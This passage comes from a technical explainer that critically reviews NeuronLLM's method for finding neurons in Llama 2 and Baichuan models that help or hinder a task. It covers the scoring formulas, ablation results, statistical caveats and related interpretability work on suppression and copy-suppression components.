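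Using the correct letter's probability, p, as the target affects how much each question counts. If a neuron adds 1 to that letter's logit per unit of activation, p changes at a rate of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Near the model's actual activations, a question on which the model is undecided therefore counts about 25 times as much as one on which it is nearly certain, whether right or wrong. If the target were the logarithm of p, the rate would be 1 − p, and confident mistakes would count most.

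Unlike QRNCA, NeuronLLM doesn't rescale each question's scores before combining them, so one undecided question can dominate the ranking.

Unlike Truth Neurons, NeuronLLM also has no step that removes questions the model gets wrong. Li, Cao and colleagues took a wrong answer as a sign that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. There is a good case for keeping such questions when looking for hindering neurons. If the model has the knowledge but something pushes it towards another option, we would expect that push to be strongest when it answers wrongly.

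### Combining the questions

NeuronLLM next makes two lists for each question: the 5,000 neurons with the highest example scores and the 5,000 with the lowest. In Llama 2-7B, each list contains about 1.4% of the feed-forward neurons. If a neuron is on a top list for one question and a bottom list for another, NeuronLLM treats it as ambiguous and sets its final score to zero. For the rest, the ACE score is:

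ACE(n) = Σⱼ Iⱼ(n) × ESⱼ(n)

The sum runs over the five questions. Iⱼ(n) is 1 if the neuron is on either list for question j, and 0 otherwise. The 100 neurons with the highest ACE scores form the helping group, and the 100 with the lowest form the hindering group.

A toy example with four neurons and three questions shows how this works. Suppose a neuron needs a score of at least +2 percentage points to make a top list and −2 or lower to make a bottom list, and we select one neuron for each group.

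| Neuron | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Plain sum | ACE score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | +3 | +4 | +3 | +10 | +10 | Not selected |
| S | +15 | −1 | −1 | +13 | +15 | Helping |
| T | +9 | +8 | −3 | +14 | 0 | Dropped as ambiguous |
| U | −4 | −1 | −5 | −10 | −9 | Hindering |

S is chosen over R, even though R helps on every question and S helps on only one. S does slight harm on the other two, but those scores are too small to make a list and so are ignored. There is some reason to choose S, since its average effect across the three questions is larger than R's. But it is chosen entirely because of question 1, and we have little reason to expect it to help on a fourth question.

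T has the highest plain sum, but NeuronLLM drops it because one score is just past the cut-off. If that score had been −1 instead of −3, T would have ranked first with 17. The rule does offer some protection against letter neurons, whose scores can be positive on one question and negative on the next. It also becomes stricter with every question added, because a single appearance on the wrong list removes a neuron.

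Neither formula requires a neuron to contribute consistently across the shuffled versions, although Li, Pang and colleagues argue that neurons relevant to a task should. Scores of +17, −1 and −1 on the three versions of a question add up to +15, the same as three scores of +5. The lists don't filter much either. The five top lists together hold between 5,000 and 25,000 different neurons, and only 100 are selected, so selection depends mostly on the size of the sum.

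Earlier methods did require neurons to recur. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) wrote several prompts for each fact and listed the neurons that scored above 20% of the maximum on each prompt. They first kept only neurons that appeared on the lists for more than 70% of the prompts, then adjusted that share until they had two to five neurons on average. In the toy example, a 70% rule would keep R and reject S and T. The 40% rule in *Truth Neurons* would also reject S.

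Li, Pang and colleagues compared summing with a count-based method derived from Knowledge Neurons, using a similar target for both. When they tried to lower accuracy, summing had a larger average effect in Llama 2-7B, but counting had a slightly larger effect in the other two models. So their results don't show that summing is generally better.

### Amplifying one group and silencing the other

To test the selected neurons, Li, Pang and colleagues silence or double them, as Dai and colleagues did in BERT. There, silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. NeuronLLM applies these edits to both groups at once:

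| Intervention | Helping neurons | Hindering neurons | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancer | Double | Silence | Better performance |
| Degrader | Silence | Double | Worse performance |

Editing all 200 neurons would give the joint intervention an unfair advantage over editing one group of 100. The researchers therefore allow 100 edits in total, for example 70 helping neurons and 30 hindering ones. They try different splits in steps of 10% and report the best result.

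Choosing among splits creates a different advantage. There are 11 splits, including both extremes, and the best of 11 results will usually look better than a typical one even if the differences are due to chance. At each extreme, only one group is edited, so the best split should do at least as well as either group alone on whichever measure the researchers use to choose it. Methods that find only helping neurons have no split to choose, so they get just one attempt.

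### Accuracy and comprehension

The main measure is relative accuracy change (RAC):

RAC = |original accuracy − accuracy after the edit| / original accuracy × 100%

Accuracy here is the share of all shuffled versions that the model answers correctly. The absolute value doesn't show the direction of the change, so Li, Pang and colleagues write "Fail" when an edit has the opposite of the intended effect.

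RAC is relative to starting accuracy, so the same RAC can leave a model above chance on one task and below it on another. Llama 2-7B starts at 60% on the entity task and 43% on chunking, which involves dividing a sentence into phrases. A 50% reduction lowers its accuracy to 30% on the entity task and 21.5% on chunking, while guessing would score about 25% on either.

The other measure, relative comprehension change (RCC), uses the same formula but replaces accuracy with the share of questions the model "understands". A question counts as understood if the model answers at least two of its three versions correctly.

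This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't eliminate it. A model that guesses at random has a 1/64 chance of getting all three versions right and a 9/64 chance of getting exactly two right, so it would appear to understand 15.6% of the questions.

The standard is also fairly lenient. Llama 2-7B counted as understanding 50 of the 100 chunking questions, but it answered only about 129 of the 300 versions correctly (43%). Getting every version of those 50 questions right would have given it at least 150 correct answers, so it must have got one version wrong on at least 20 of them.

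### Four tasks and three models

The tasks range from classifying single names to reasoning about everyday situations.

| Task | Source | What the model chooses | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD, based on English Wikipedia | The type of a name, such as person or event | Three other types, picked at random |
| Chunking | A simplified set based on CoNLL-2000 | The correct division of a sentence into phrases | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them and the researchers reviewed them |
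| Sentiment classification | SST-3, sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative or neutral | The other two labels and "not sure" |
| Commonsense reasoning | CommonsenseQA | An answer that depends on everyday knowledge | Three of the original four wrong answers |

Li, Pang and colleagues wanted tasks that the models could already do to some extent, since there is no mechanism to find in a model that cannot do the task. They simplified the chunking task because all three models scored below 20% on the original.

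The design of the answer options may affect which neurons NeuronLLM finds. In the sentiment task, "not sure" is never the correct answer, so a neuron that makes the model avoid that option would raise the correct answer's share on every question, even if it had no connection with positive or negative language. In the chunking task, the model might learn to recognise wrong answers by how Gemini writes them, although the manual review makes obvious giveaways less likely.

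The three models, all from 2023, are Meta's Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, and Baichuan 2-7B from the Chinese company Baichuan. For each task, the researchers tested them on 100 questions, or 300 shuffled versions. They chose 50 questions that Llama 2-7B understood and 50 that it did not, so that its performance could rise or fall. The table gives accuracy followed by the share of questions understood, both in per cent and before any intervention.

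| Task | Llama 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 60 / 50 | 70 / 72 | 74 / 75 |
| Chunking | 43 / 50 | 53 / 57 | 44 / 45 |
| Sentiment classification | 56 / 50 | 54 / 58 | 57 / 55 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 56 / 50 | 67 / 67 | 66 / 66 |

Only Llama 2-7B has an even split, because it was used to choose the questions. Llama 2-13B understood 75 of the entity questions, so even a perfect score would raise its comprehension by only 33%, while Llama 2-7B could double its own. This makes it hard to compare improvements between models. The samples are also small, so understanding one more question raises Llama 2-7B's comprehension by 2%.

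## What happens when the two groups are silenced or amplified?

With 100 edits, Li and colleagues could lower the accuracy of the two 7-billion-parameter models to roughly chance, but they could not raise it nearly as much. The degrader silences helping neurons and doubles hindering ones, and the enhancer does the reverse. The table converts their relative changes into absolute accuracy, in per cent.

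| Model | Task | Before | Degrader | Enhancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Entity recognition | 60 | 28 | 75 |
| | Chunking | 43 | 28 | 46 |
| | Sentiment | 56 | 19 | 70 |
| | Commonsense | 56 | 28 | 61 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | Entity recognition | 70 | 25 | 88 |
| | Chunking | 53 | 26 | 61 |
| | Sentiment | 54 | 29 | 75 |
| | Commonsense | 67 | 29 | 74 |
| Llama 2-13B | Entity recognition | 74 | 50 | 81 |
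| | Chunking | 44 | 31 | 51 |
| | Sentiment | 57 | 36 | 59 |
| | Commonsense | 66 | 44 | 71 |

Llama 2-7B's accuracy on entity recognition fell by 32 points or rose by 15, depending on how the two groups were adjusted. In the two smaller models, seven of the eight degraded scores are between 25% and 29%, close to the 25% or so expected from guessing. The eighth is 19%, on sentiment, where a model can score below chance by often choosing "not sure", which is never the correct answer.

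Relative changes can make small improvements look larger. On sentiment, the enhancer raised Llama 2-13B's accuracy by 2.9% of its starting value. That is less than 2 points, or five more correct answers out of 300, and the model understood no more questions than before. If the edit changed exactly five answers, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, all five would get better by chance one time in 32. If the edit made some answers wrong while correcting others, a net gain of five would be even weaker evidence that the enhancer helps.

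Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results and report no repeat runs with different scoring questions. Their random baseline gives a rough idea of the noise. Editing 100 random neurons raised accuracy by up to about 1.3 points, so a fall of 32 points is clearly real, but a gain of 2 points may be noise. However, the random neurons came from all the feed-forward layers, while NeuronLLM's groups are concentrated in the middle and last layers. A random control matched by layer would be a stricter test.

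### How much do the hindering neurons add?

NeuronLLM also moved accuracy further than every competing method. Each cell below gives the average reduction and then the average increase over the four tasks, both as a percentage of starting accuracy. "Fail" means accuracy moved the wrong way.

| Method | Llama 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronLLM | 51.4 / 16.7 | 54.2 / 22.8 | 33.0 / 9.2 |
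| Truth Neurons | 34.6 / 8.9 | 16.3 / 8.5 | 4.6 / 6.6 |
| QRNCA | 30.3 / 6.8 | 18.7 / Fail | 4.0 / 5.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 12.8 / 6.0 | 23.7 / 3.8 | 5.4 / 5.8 |
| Most active neurons | Fail / 0.0 | 0.4 / Fail | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| Random neurons | Fail / 0.7 | Fail / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.6 |

The baselines are not entirely comparable. Li and colleagues summed scores over questions for Truth Neurons and QRNCA as they did for NeuronLLM, which probably helped these two methods, since neither was built for whole tasks. In Llama 2-7B, some comprehension changes for Knowledge Neurons and random neurons, such as 12.5% and 7.5%, are not whole numbers of the 50 questions that the model understood, so the researchers probably tested those baselines on a slightly different sample. They also counted failures inconsistently in the averages. QRNCA's three successful reductions in Llama 2-7B would average 29.7%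 if the failed fourth one counted as zero, but the reported average is 30.3%. These problems are too small to explain NeuronLLM's lead.

Much of that lead remains when the hindering neurons are left unedited. When Li and colleagues silenced only NeuronLLM's helping neurons, accuracy fell by 42.1% in Llama 2-7B, 46.0% in Baichuan 2-7B and 22.8% in Llama 2-13B. That accounts for about 45%, 78% and 64% of the lead over Truth Neurons, respectively. This comparison is also cleaner, because both methods edit 100 helping neurons and neither requires choosing how to split the edits between groups.

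To see what the hindering neurons contribute, the researchers kept the rival scores and also took neurons from the negative end of each ranking. Both rivals improved:

| Score | Edit | Llama 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Neurons | Lower accuracy | 34.6 → 39.7 | 16.3 → 33.4 | 4.6 → 15.2 |
| Truth Neurons | Raise accuracy | 8.9 → 13.3 | 8.5 → 19.0 | 6.6 → 7.9 |
| QRNCA | Lower accuracy | 30.3 → 35.4 | 18.7 → 34.3 | 4.0 → 14.4 |
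| QRNCA | Raise accuracy | 6.8 → 11.8 | Fail → 14.4 | 5.9 → 7.1 |

So the negative end of a ranking is useful even when another method produced the scores. Li and colleagues also suggest that the antagonism between the groups intensifies in larger models, but their evidence is thin. They tested only one 13-billion-parameter model, the smaller Baichuan model gained more in absolute terms, and the larger Llama model gained the least when the aim was to raise accuracy. In that model, Truth Neurons' hindering neurons lowered accuracy by 13.1% on their own, so they could account for most of the 15.2% without the other group.

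The best evidence that hindering neurons exist comes from silencing them alone. Silencing NeuronLLM's 100 hindering neurons raised sentiment accuracy from 56% to 70% in Llama 2-7B and from 54% to 71% in Baichuan 2-7B. A fall in accuracy after doubling a neuron's activation is ambiguous, because doubling can damage a model in many ways. It is much harder to explain a gain of 14 or 17 points as general damage. On chunking in Llama 2-7B, however, silencing the hindering neurons lowered accuracy.

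### From 10 neurons to 500

Li and colleagues also varied the number of edits, but only for Llama 2-7B on commonsense questions. The model's accuracy was 56% before any edits, and the table shows its accuracy after each one.

| Neurons edited | NeuronLLM, raised | NeuronLLM, lowered | Truth Neurons, lowered | QRNCA, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 47 | Fail | 56 |
| 25 | 60 | 38 | 55 | 55 |
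| 50 | 60 | 32 | Fail | Fail |
| 100 | 61 | 28 | 51 | Fail |
| 200 | 63 | 27 | 42 | 49 |
| 500 | 62 | 27 | 38 | 40 |

With 25 neurons, NeuronLLM lowered accuracy as far as Truth Neurons did with 500. With ten neurons, about 0.003% of those in the feed-forward blocks, accuracy fell by nearly 10 points. Li and colleagues describe diminishing returns beyond 100 neurons, but accuracy had already fallen to 28% and had little room to fall further, since guessing gives 25%. There may be many more relevant neurons whose effect this measure can't detect.

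The rising curve is different because it nearly levels off far below its ceiling. Editing ten neurons added 4 points, and the best result with any number of neurons added only 6. These edits do not remove whatever keeps the model from answering the other 37% of questions.

This was also the task where NeuronLLM had its largest lead over Truth Neurons. With 100 edits in Llama 2-7B, NeuronLLM lowered accuracy by about 23 points more on commonsense questions, but by less than 4 points more on entity recognition and less than 2 on sentiment. A budget test on sentiment might show little difference between the methods.

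### Do the wrong options move with the right one?

An edit can make the correct option more probable by taking probability from the wrong options, or by making the model more likely to answer with any letter. To distinguish these effects, Li and colleagues tracked the probabilities of all four options on 300 entity questions. Amplifying QRNCA's neurons made the correct option more probable in 245 questions, and in 151 of those at least one wrong option rose too. This happened in 62 of 251 questions for NeuronLLM's helping neurons, and in 40 of 244 when both NeuronLLM groups were edited together.

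Lowering performance shows more clearly what each group does. Silencing the helping neurons cut the correct option's probability by an average of 54% of its starting value, and adding hindering neurons to the edit barely changed that figure, to 53%. But it nearly doubled the average rise in the wrong options' probabilities, from 340% to 637%. Options that start close to zero inflate these increases, but the contrast suggests that the hindering neurons work mainly by promoting wrong answers, like neuron Q in the earlier worked example.

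Neither group is perfectly selective. In 47 of the 281 questions where the joint edit lowered the probability of the correct option, all four letters lost probability, so other tokens must have gained it. When only the helping neurons were edited, this happened in 81 of 284 questions.

### Does editing both groups beat editing one?

Li and colleagues claim that the two groups and their "coordinated interaction" determine performance. As evidence, they compare editing 100 helping neurons, 100 hindering neurons, and a mixture of 100. The averages below are again percentages of starting accuracy.

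| Model | Edit | Helping only | Hindering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Lower | 42.1 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| | Raise | 14.3 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | Lower | 46.0 | 28.9 | 54.2 |
| | Raise | 19.3 | 19.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2-13B | Lower | 22.8 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| | Raise | 7.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |

The "both" column always has the highest value, but that is nearly inevitable. It reports the best of 11 mixing ratios, which include both single-group edits, so it should never score below either of them on the measure used to choose the ratio. The researchers describe no separate set of questions for choosing the ratio, so they apparently chose it on the same 100 questions they used to measure the result.

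The full results contain 24 comparisons for NeuronLLM across three models, four tasks and two directions. On accuracy, "both" is better than the better single group in 13 of them, equal in 9 and worse in 2. On comprehension, measured by the number of questions understood, the counts are 14, 9 and 1. "Both" is better on comprehension in the two cases where it is worse on accuracy, and it ties for the best accuracy in the one case where it is worse on comprehension. We would expect this pattern if the researchers sometimes picked the ratio by accuracy and sometimes by comprehension.

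A mixed ratio won 13 of the 24 comparisons, which does not support the claim. If all 11 ratios were equally good and chance alone decided which came first, one of the nine mixed ratios would win 82% of the time, or in about 20 of the 24 comparisons, before allowing for ties.

In eight of the mixture's 13 wins, it changed only one to seven more answers out of 300 than the better single group did. Choosing the best of 11 results could easily produce margins like these. The other five margins range from 15 to 62 answers, or 5 to 21 percentage points, and are harder to explain this way. All five came from attempts to lower accuracy. When the aim was to raise it, the mixture's largest advantage was just over 2 points.

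A few results look even more like cooperation. With Truth Neurons' scores for sentiment in Baichuan 2-7B, silencing 100 helping neurons reduced the number of correct answers by 6, and doubling 100 hindering neurons reduced it by 14. Editing a mixture of only 100 neurons from the two groups reduced it by 53. With NeuronLLM's own scores, the mixture did more damage than the two single-group edits combined in two of the 12 attempts to lower accuracy. Even such results can arise when the two groups act independently.

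### Adding up and interacting

Two groups of neurons add up if editing both changes the output by the sum of the separate changes. They interact if the joint change is larger or smaller than that sum:

interaction = change from both − change from helping − change from hindering

A mixture can have a larger effect than a single group in two ways that don't involve any interaction. The first is a result of the rankings. Each group's best neurons are at the top of its list, so a mixture of 50 and 50 replaces the weaker half of one list with the stronger half of the other. Suppose that in each group the top 50 neurons together shift the correct option's logit by 1.5 and the next 50 shift it by 0.5. A hundred neurons from one group then shift it by 2, while 50 from each shift it by 3.

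The other way comes from accuracy, which changes only when the model's first choice changes. On one entity question, the model originally gave the correct type, "organization", a probability of 99% among the four options. Silencing helping neurons lowered this to 77%, but the answer stayed correct, so accuracy did not change. Doubling hindering neurons lowered it to 35% and the mixture lowered it to 19%, and both times "art" became the first choice. When an edit removes most of the model's margin on many questions without changing the answers, a second edit of the same strength can change many of those answers.

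A real interaction requires that editing one group changes what the other does. Suppose a helping neuron in layer 15 normally reduces the activation of a hindering neuron in layer 20. The helping neuron adds 1 to the correct option's lead, and the hindering neuron subtracts its activation, which is 2. If we silence the helping neuron, the hindering neuron's activation rises to 3, so the lead falls by 1 directly and by another 1 through the hindering neuron. Doubling the hindering neuron alone lowers the lead by 2. If the effects added up, doing both would lower it by 4, but it falls by 5 because we are doubling an activation of 3 instead of 2. This would be coordination in the sense the biological analogy suggests. It is possible in these models, since Li and colleagues found both groups spread over similar layers.

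A two-by-two experiment could tell these explanations apart. It would work like this:

1. Use one set of questions to score the neurons, and a second set to choose how many to take from each group.
2. Fix the choice, for example at 50 helping and 50 hindering neurons.
3. On a third set, run the model with neither group edited, with each one edited alone and with both edited, always using the same 50 neurons from a group.
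4. Measure the correct option's margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit among the wrong options, as well as accuracy.

The single-group edits here involve 50 neurons rather than 100, because using 100 would again mix up the effect of combining groups with the effect of going further down a ranking.

Here is an invented example with 100 test questions. Before any edit, the correct option has a margin of +3 on 20 questions, +1.5 on 30, +0.5 on 10 and −1 on 40. Editing either group lowers every margin by 1, whether or not we also edit the other.

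| Helping neurons | Hindering neurons | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.7 | 60% |
| Silenced | Unchanged | −0.3 | 50% |
| Unchanged | Doubled | −0.3 | 50% |
| Silenced | Doubled | −1.3 | 20% |

The joint edit lowers the average margin by 2, which equals the sum of the two separate drops of 1, so the interaction is zero. But accuracy falls by 40 points, while the separate falls add up to only 20. Someone looking only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the two groups cooperate strongly, when they are independent. If the average margin in the last row were −2.3, the interaction would be −1, and each group's edit would make the other's more damaging. If it were −0.6, their effects would overlap.

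The experiment should also include a control in which 50 random neurons from the same layers replace one of the groups. Otherwise, an interaction might mean only that a damaged model is more fragile. The researchers would need to calculate uncertainty over questions rather than individual answers, because three shuffled versions of a question are not independent. The experiment doesn't need much computing, since each test prompt takes four runs of the model plus the controls.

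### When do neuron effects add up?

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on NeuronLLM's groups, but other researchers have measured whether the effects of neurons add up. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, use a simple criterion for a pair of neurons i and j:

ε = |ΔFᵢⱼ − ΔFᵢ − ΔFⱼ| / |ΔFᵢⱼ|

F is a difference in logits between two sets of tokens, ΔFᵢ and ΔFⱼ are the changes from silencing each neuron alone, and ΔFᵢⱼ is the change from silencing both. If silencing one neuron lowers F by 0.5, silencing the other lowers it by 0.3, and silencing both lowers it by 1, then ε is 0.2, meaning that the separate effects add up to a fifth less than the joint effect.

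The transformer's design suggests where to expect such a gap. Two neurons in the same layer receive the same input, so silencing one cannot change the other's activation, but it can change the activations of neurons in later layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that effects within a layer add up exactly. This is strictly true only of what the layer writes to the residual stream, because later layers and the final rescaling may not respond in proportion to the combined change.

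The researchers tested every pair among the 15 highest-ranked neurons in each of four models, or 105 pairs per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, ε averaged 0.064 for pairs in the same layer and 0.259 for pairs in different layers. In Qwen3-4B, it was about 0.02 for both kinds, after they restricted the test to pairs in which at least one neuron had a clearly measurable effect. The results for the other two models were unusable. Their neurons had such small individual effects that calculating ε meant dividing a noisy number by one close to zero, which gave values of 0.7 or more.

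Liu and colleagues also measured interactions in 184 cross-layer pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, to test whether their sum for each prompt explained the part of the total effect that single neurons left out. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.18, and the researchers conclude that the interactions are noise, not a systematic correction. With 16 prompts, though, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6.

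A more basic difficulty in going from pairs to groups is that interactions too small to detect in any one pair can add up to a large effect. A set of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs. Suppose each neuron lowers F by 0.02, so that the separate effects add up to 2. If each pair lowers F by an additional 0.0002, a hundredth of one neuron's effect, ε for a pair is about 0.005, which is too small for any experiment to detect. Over all the pairs, the additional effect comes to almost 1, about half the sum of the separate effects. Researchers therefore have to edit whole groups to find out whether two groups interact.

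*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested all 4,095 combinations of 12 neurons in three small models by replacing the neurons' activations with those from another prompt, using questions that take two steps to answer. Adding the neurons' separate effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between combinations, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed clearly from this pattern. But a combination typically had about a fifth less effect than the sum of its neurons' separate effects, which fits the idea that many overlaps too small to detect in pairs can build up in a larger set.

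Larger departures occur when some parts of a model can stand in for others. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons involved in choosing "an" before a vowel. The researchers silenced nearly all the other neurons in the same layers, then tested all 64 combinations of the six. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Losing any one of the six neurons gave a divergence of 0.06 to 0.07. Losing a particular two gave 0.65, and losing a third as well gave 2.20. Doubling a small shift in the logits roughly quadruples the divergence, which explains part of this increase. But the divergence rose about tenfold from one lost neuron to two, which suggests that the remaining neurons had been making up for each missing one.

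Attention heads, the separate units of an attention block, can behave in the same way. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined 11 heads that help GPT-2 small, an early language model, predict which of two people a sentence is about to name. Disabling the three main heads lowered the right name's lead by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. Disabling all 11 lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of 11 heads, the combined effect was roughly equal to the sum. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that the effects of early feed-forward layers in the same model also don't simply add up, on a task where the model completes a date with a later year. One layer mattered more after the researchers disabled either of two others, while several other pairs of layers mattered less.

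These cases are relevant to the degrader. If helping neurons can compensate for each other, silencing 50 of them may have little effect and silencing 100 may have a large one, even if the hindering group isn't involved. An interaction between the two groups would be convincing only if it exceeded the interactions within each group.

The most extreme failure of additivity comes from Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked its units by how much their activations changed. They then silenced the units one after another, starting from the top, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units. For two Llama models that needed four, they tried every combination:

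| Units silenced | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Such effects are most naturally added as changes in the logarithm of perplexity. Added this way, the four separate effects in the smaller model predict a perplexity of 19.6. The search had to stop at a unit that pushed the model over the limit, so the method partly accounts for a jump at the last step. That doesn't explain why every other set of three was also fairly harmless. In their conference slides, Qin and colleagues call the units a "highly interdependent computational unit".

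They also multiplied the activations by other factors. Llama-3.3-70B has seven critical units and a normal perplexity of 5.5. Halving the units' activations raised it to 6.1, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million, but reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8. If the sign of the activations carried information, reversing it should do more harm than setting the activations to zero. The size of these activations seems to matter far more than their sign, so these units are a poor model for neurons that push an answer up or down.

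They are apparently not hidden-layer neurons either. Most belong to the last step of the feed-forward block, which combines the vectors that all the block's neurons write, so silencing one unit there removes one entry from every neuron's vector. When Qin and colleagues silenced the 1,000 highest-ranked units in the block's earlier steps, perplexity rose to 307 in the smaller Llama model and 498 in the larger one. This damage was serious but much less severe than the earlier collapse, even though they silenced 250 times as many units.

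## Why would a trained model contain neurons that hinder a task?

Training adjusts a model's weights to make correct predictions more likely, so it seems odd that silencing some of its neurons can improve its answers. There are four plausible explanations. A neuron may rank at the bottom by chance. It may suppress likely tokens because this improves predictions overall. It may serve another task or a competing answer and interfere with this one. Or it may do harm that training has not removed. A group of 100 hindering neurons could easily contain some of each.

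### Every ranking has a bottom

Suppose none of the 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama 2-7B had a stable effect on a task, and their scores were random draws from a normal distribution. The 100 lowest scores would still all be at least 3.4 standard deviations below the mean, and 3.7 below it on average. The 100 highest would be just as far above it. If we labeled the two groups "good" and "bad", we couldn't tell from the ranking alone that the labels were wrong.

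These figures are only illustrative, because real scores are not normally distributed. Each score estimates an effect that the neuron really has on the questions used, so the chance element is which questions the researchers happen to use. With only five questions, a neuron can get a very low score because it responds to a name or phrase in one of them.

One can check by scoring the selected neurons again on new questions. If the original scores are pure noise, these neurons will have no effect on average. If stable differences between neurons account for a fifth of the variance, the average score of the bottom 100 will shrink from 3.7 standard deviations to about 0.7, so the group will still hinder the task, but much less than it first appeared to.

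Chance can't fully explain NeuronLLM's results. Silencing the hindering group alone raised sentiment accuracy by 14 and 17 points in the two smaller models, on questions that Li and colleagues had not used to select the neurons. But chance remains a good explanation where silencing the group didn't help, as on chunking in Llama 2-7B. It may also explain the presence of many individual neurons in the groups that did work.

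### Attention heads that lower the right answer

The best-understood hindering components are attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct name is "Mary". The model ranked the correct name above the other one in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

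To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits, one head at a time, with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If a head helps, this should reduce the correct name's lead. Three heads stood out, and they were named name movers because they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Replacing the contributions of two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and position), increased the lead. These "negative name movers" also attend to names, but they lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For the negative heads, that name was among the five most suppressed tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

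Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge. Language models learn by reducing cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and is right 90% of the time. If it gives its first choice a probability of 99%, its average loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.47. If a component lowers that probability to 90%, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33. The component makes nine predictions out of ten slightly worse, but reduces the average loss by almost a third. On a test where the model is nearly always right, the component would appear only to hinder it.

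McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They found that it mostly works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

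The head's weights fit this description. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the head attends more strongly to that token than to any other when the model predicts it. For 84.7%, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these steps, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

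This explains why the head hinders the name task. "Mary" has already appeared in the sentence and the name movers strongly predict it, so the head suppresses it just as it would suppress "love". Here the copied word is correct, but over ordinary text as a whole, the head reduces the model's loss.

McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why training produces such heads. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed the model from overconfident to underconfident overall, which fits the hedging theory, but they point out that this could be a by-product of correcting naive copying. They also considered a theory based on GPT-2's use of the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, which could make it prone to repeating the current token. However, they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia, a family of open models that uses separate vectors.

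### Neurons that suppress tokens

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found similar behaviour in feed-forward neurons. They compared each neuron's write vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. Some neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years, and hardly affect the rest. Suppression neurons instead lower the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket.

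Neurons that promote tokens become more common after the middle of the model, but near the very end, neurons that suppress tokens suddenly outnumber them. This pattern appeared in five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, and largely held in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one alone. On a test where every answer is a year, the year-suppressing neurons would be active on most questions and lower the probability of the right answer each time.

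Neurons can also suppress information indirectly. Attention heads often attend to the first token of a text when their usual function doesn't apply, which makes their output very small. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that increase this attention and so reduce a head's output. If the task depends on that head, the neuron will hinder it, even though the neuron's write vector is unrelated to any of the answers. This could apply to hindering neurons in the middle layers, which have many attention blocks after them.

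McDougall and colleagues credit *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) with finding suppression neurons too. Another pattern in Gurnee and colleagues' data may be related. In the models they studied, which don't have gated neurons, almost all of the most frequently active neurons had write vectors nearly opposite to their read vectors. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the model, and the researchers couldn't explain them. The pattern resembles the depletion that Gerstner and Schütze found in gated neurons.

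### Neurons that lower confidence

Entropy neurons change how confident a model is without favouring any particular token. Katz and Belinkov noticed them first, and Gurnee and colleagues independently rediscovered and named them. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

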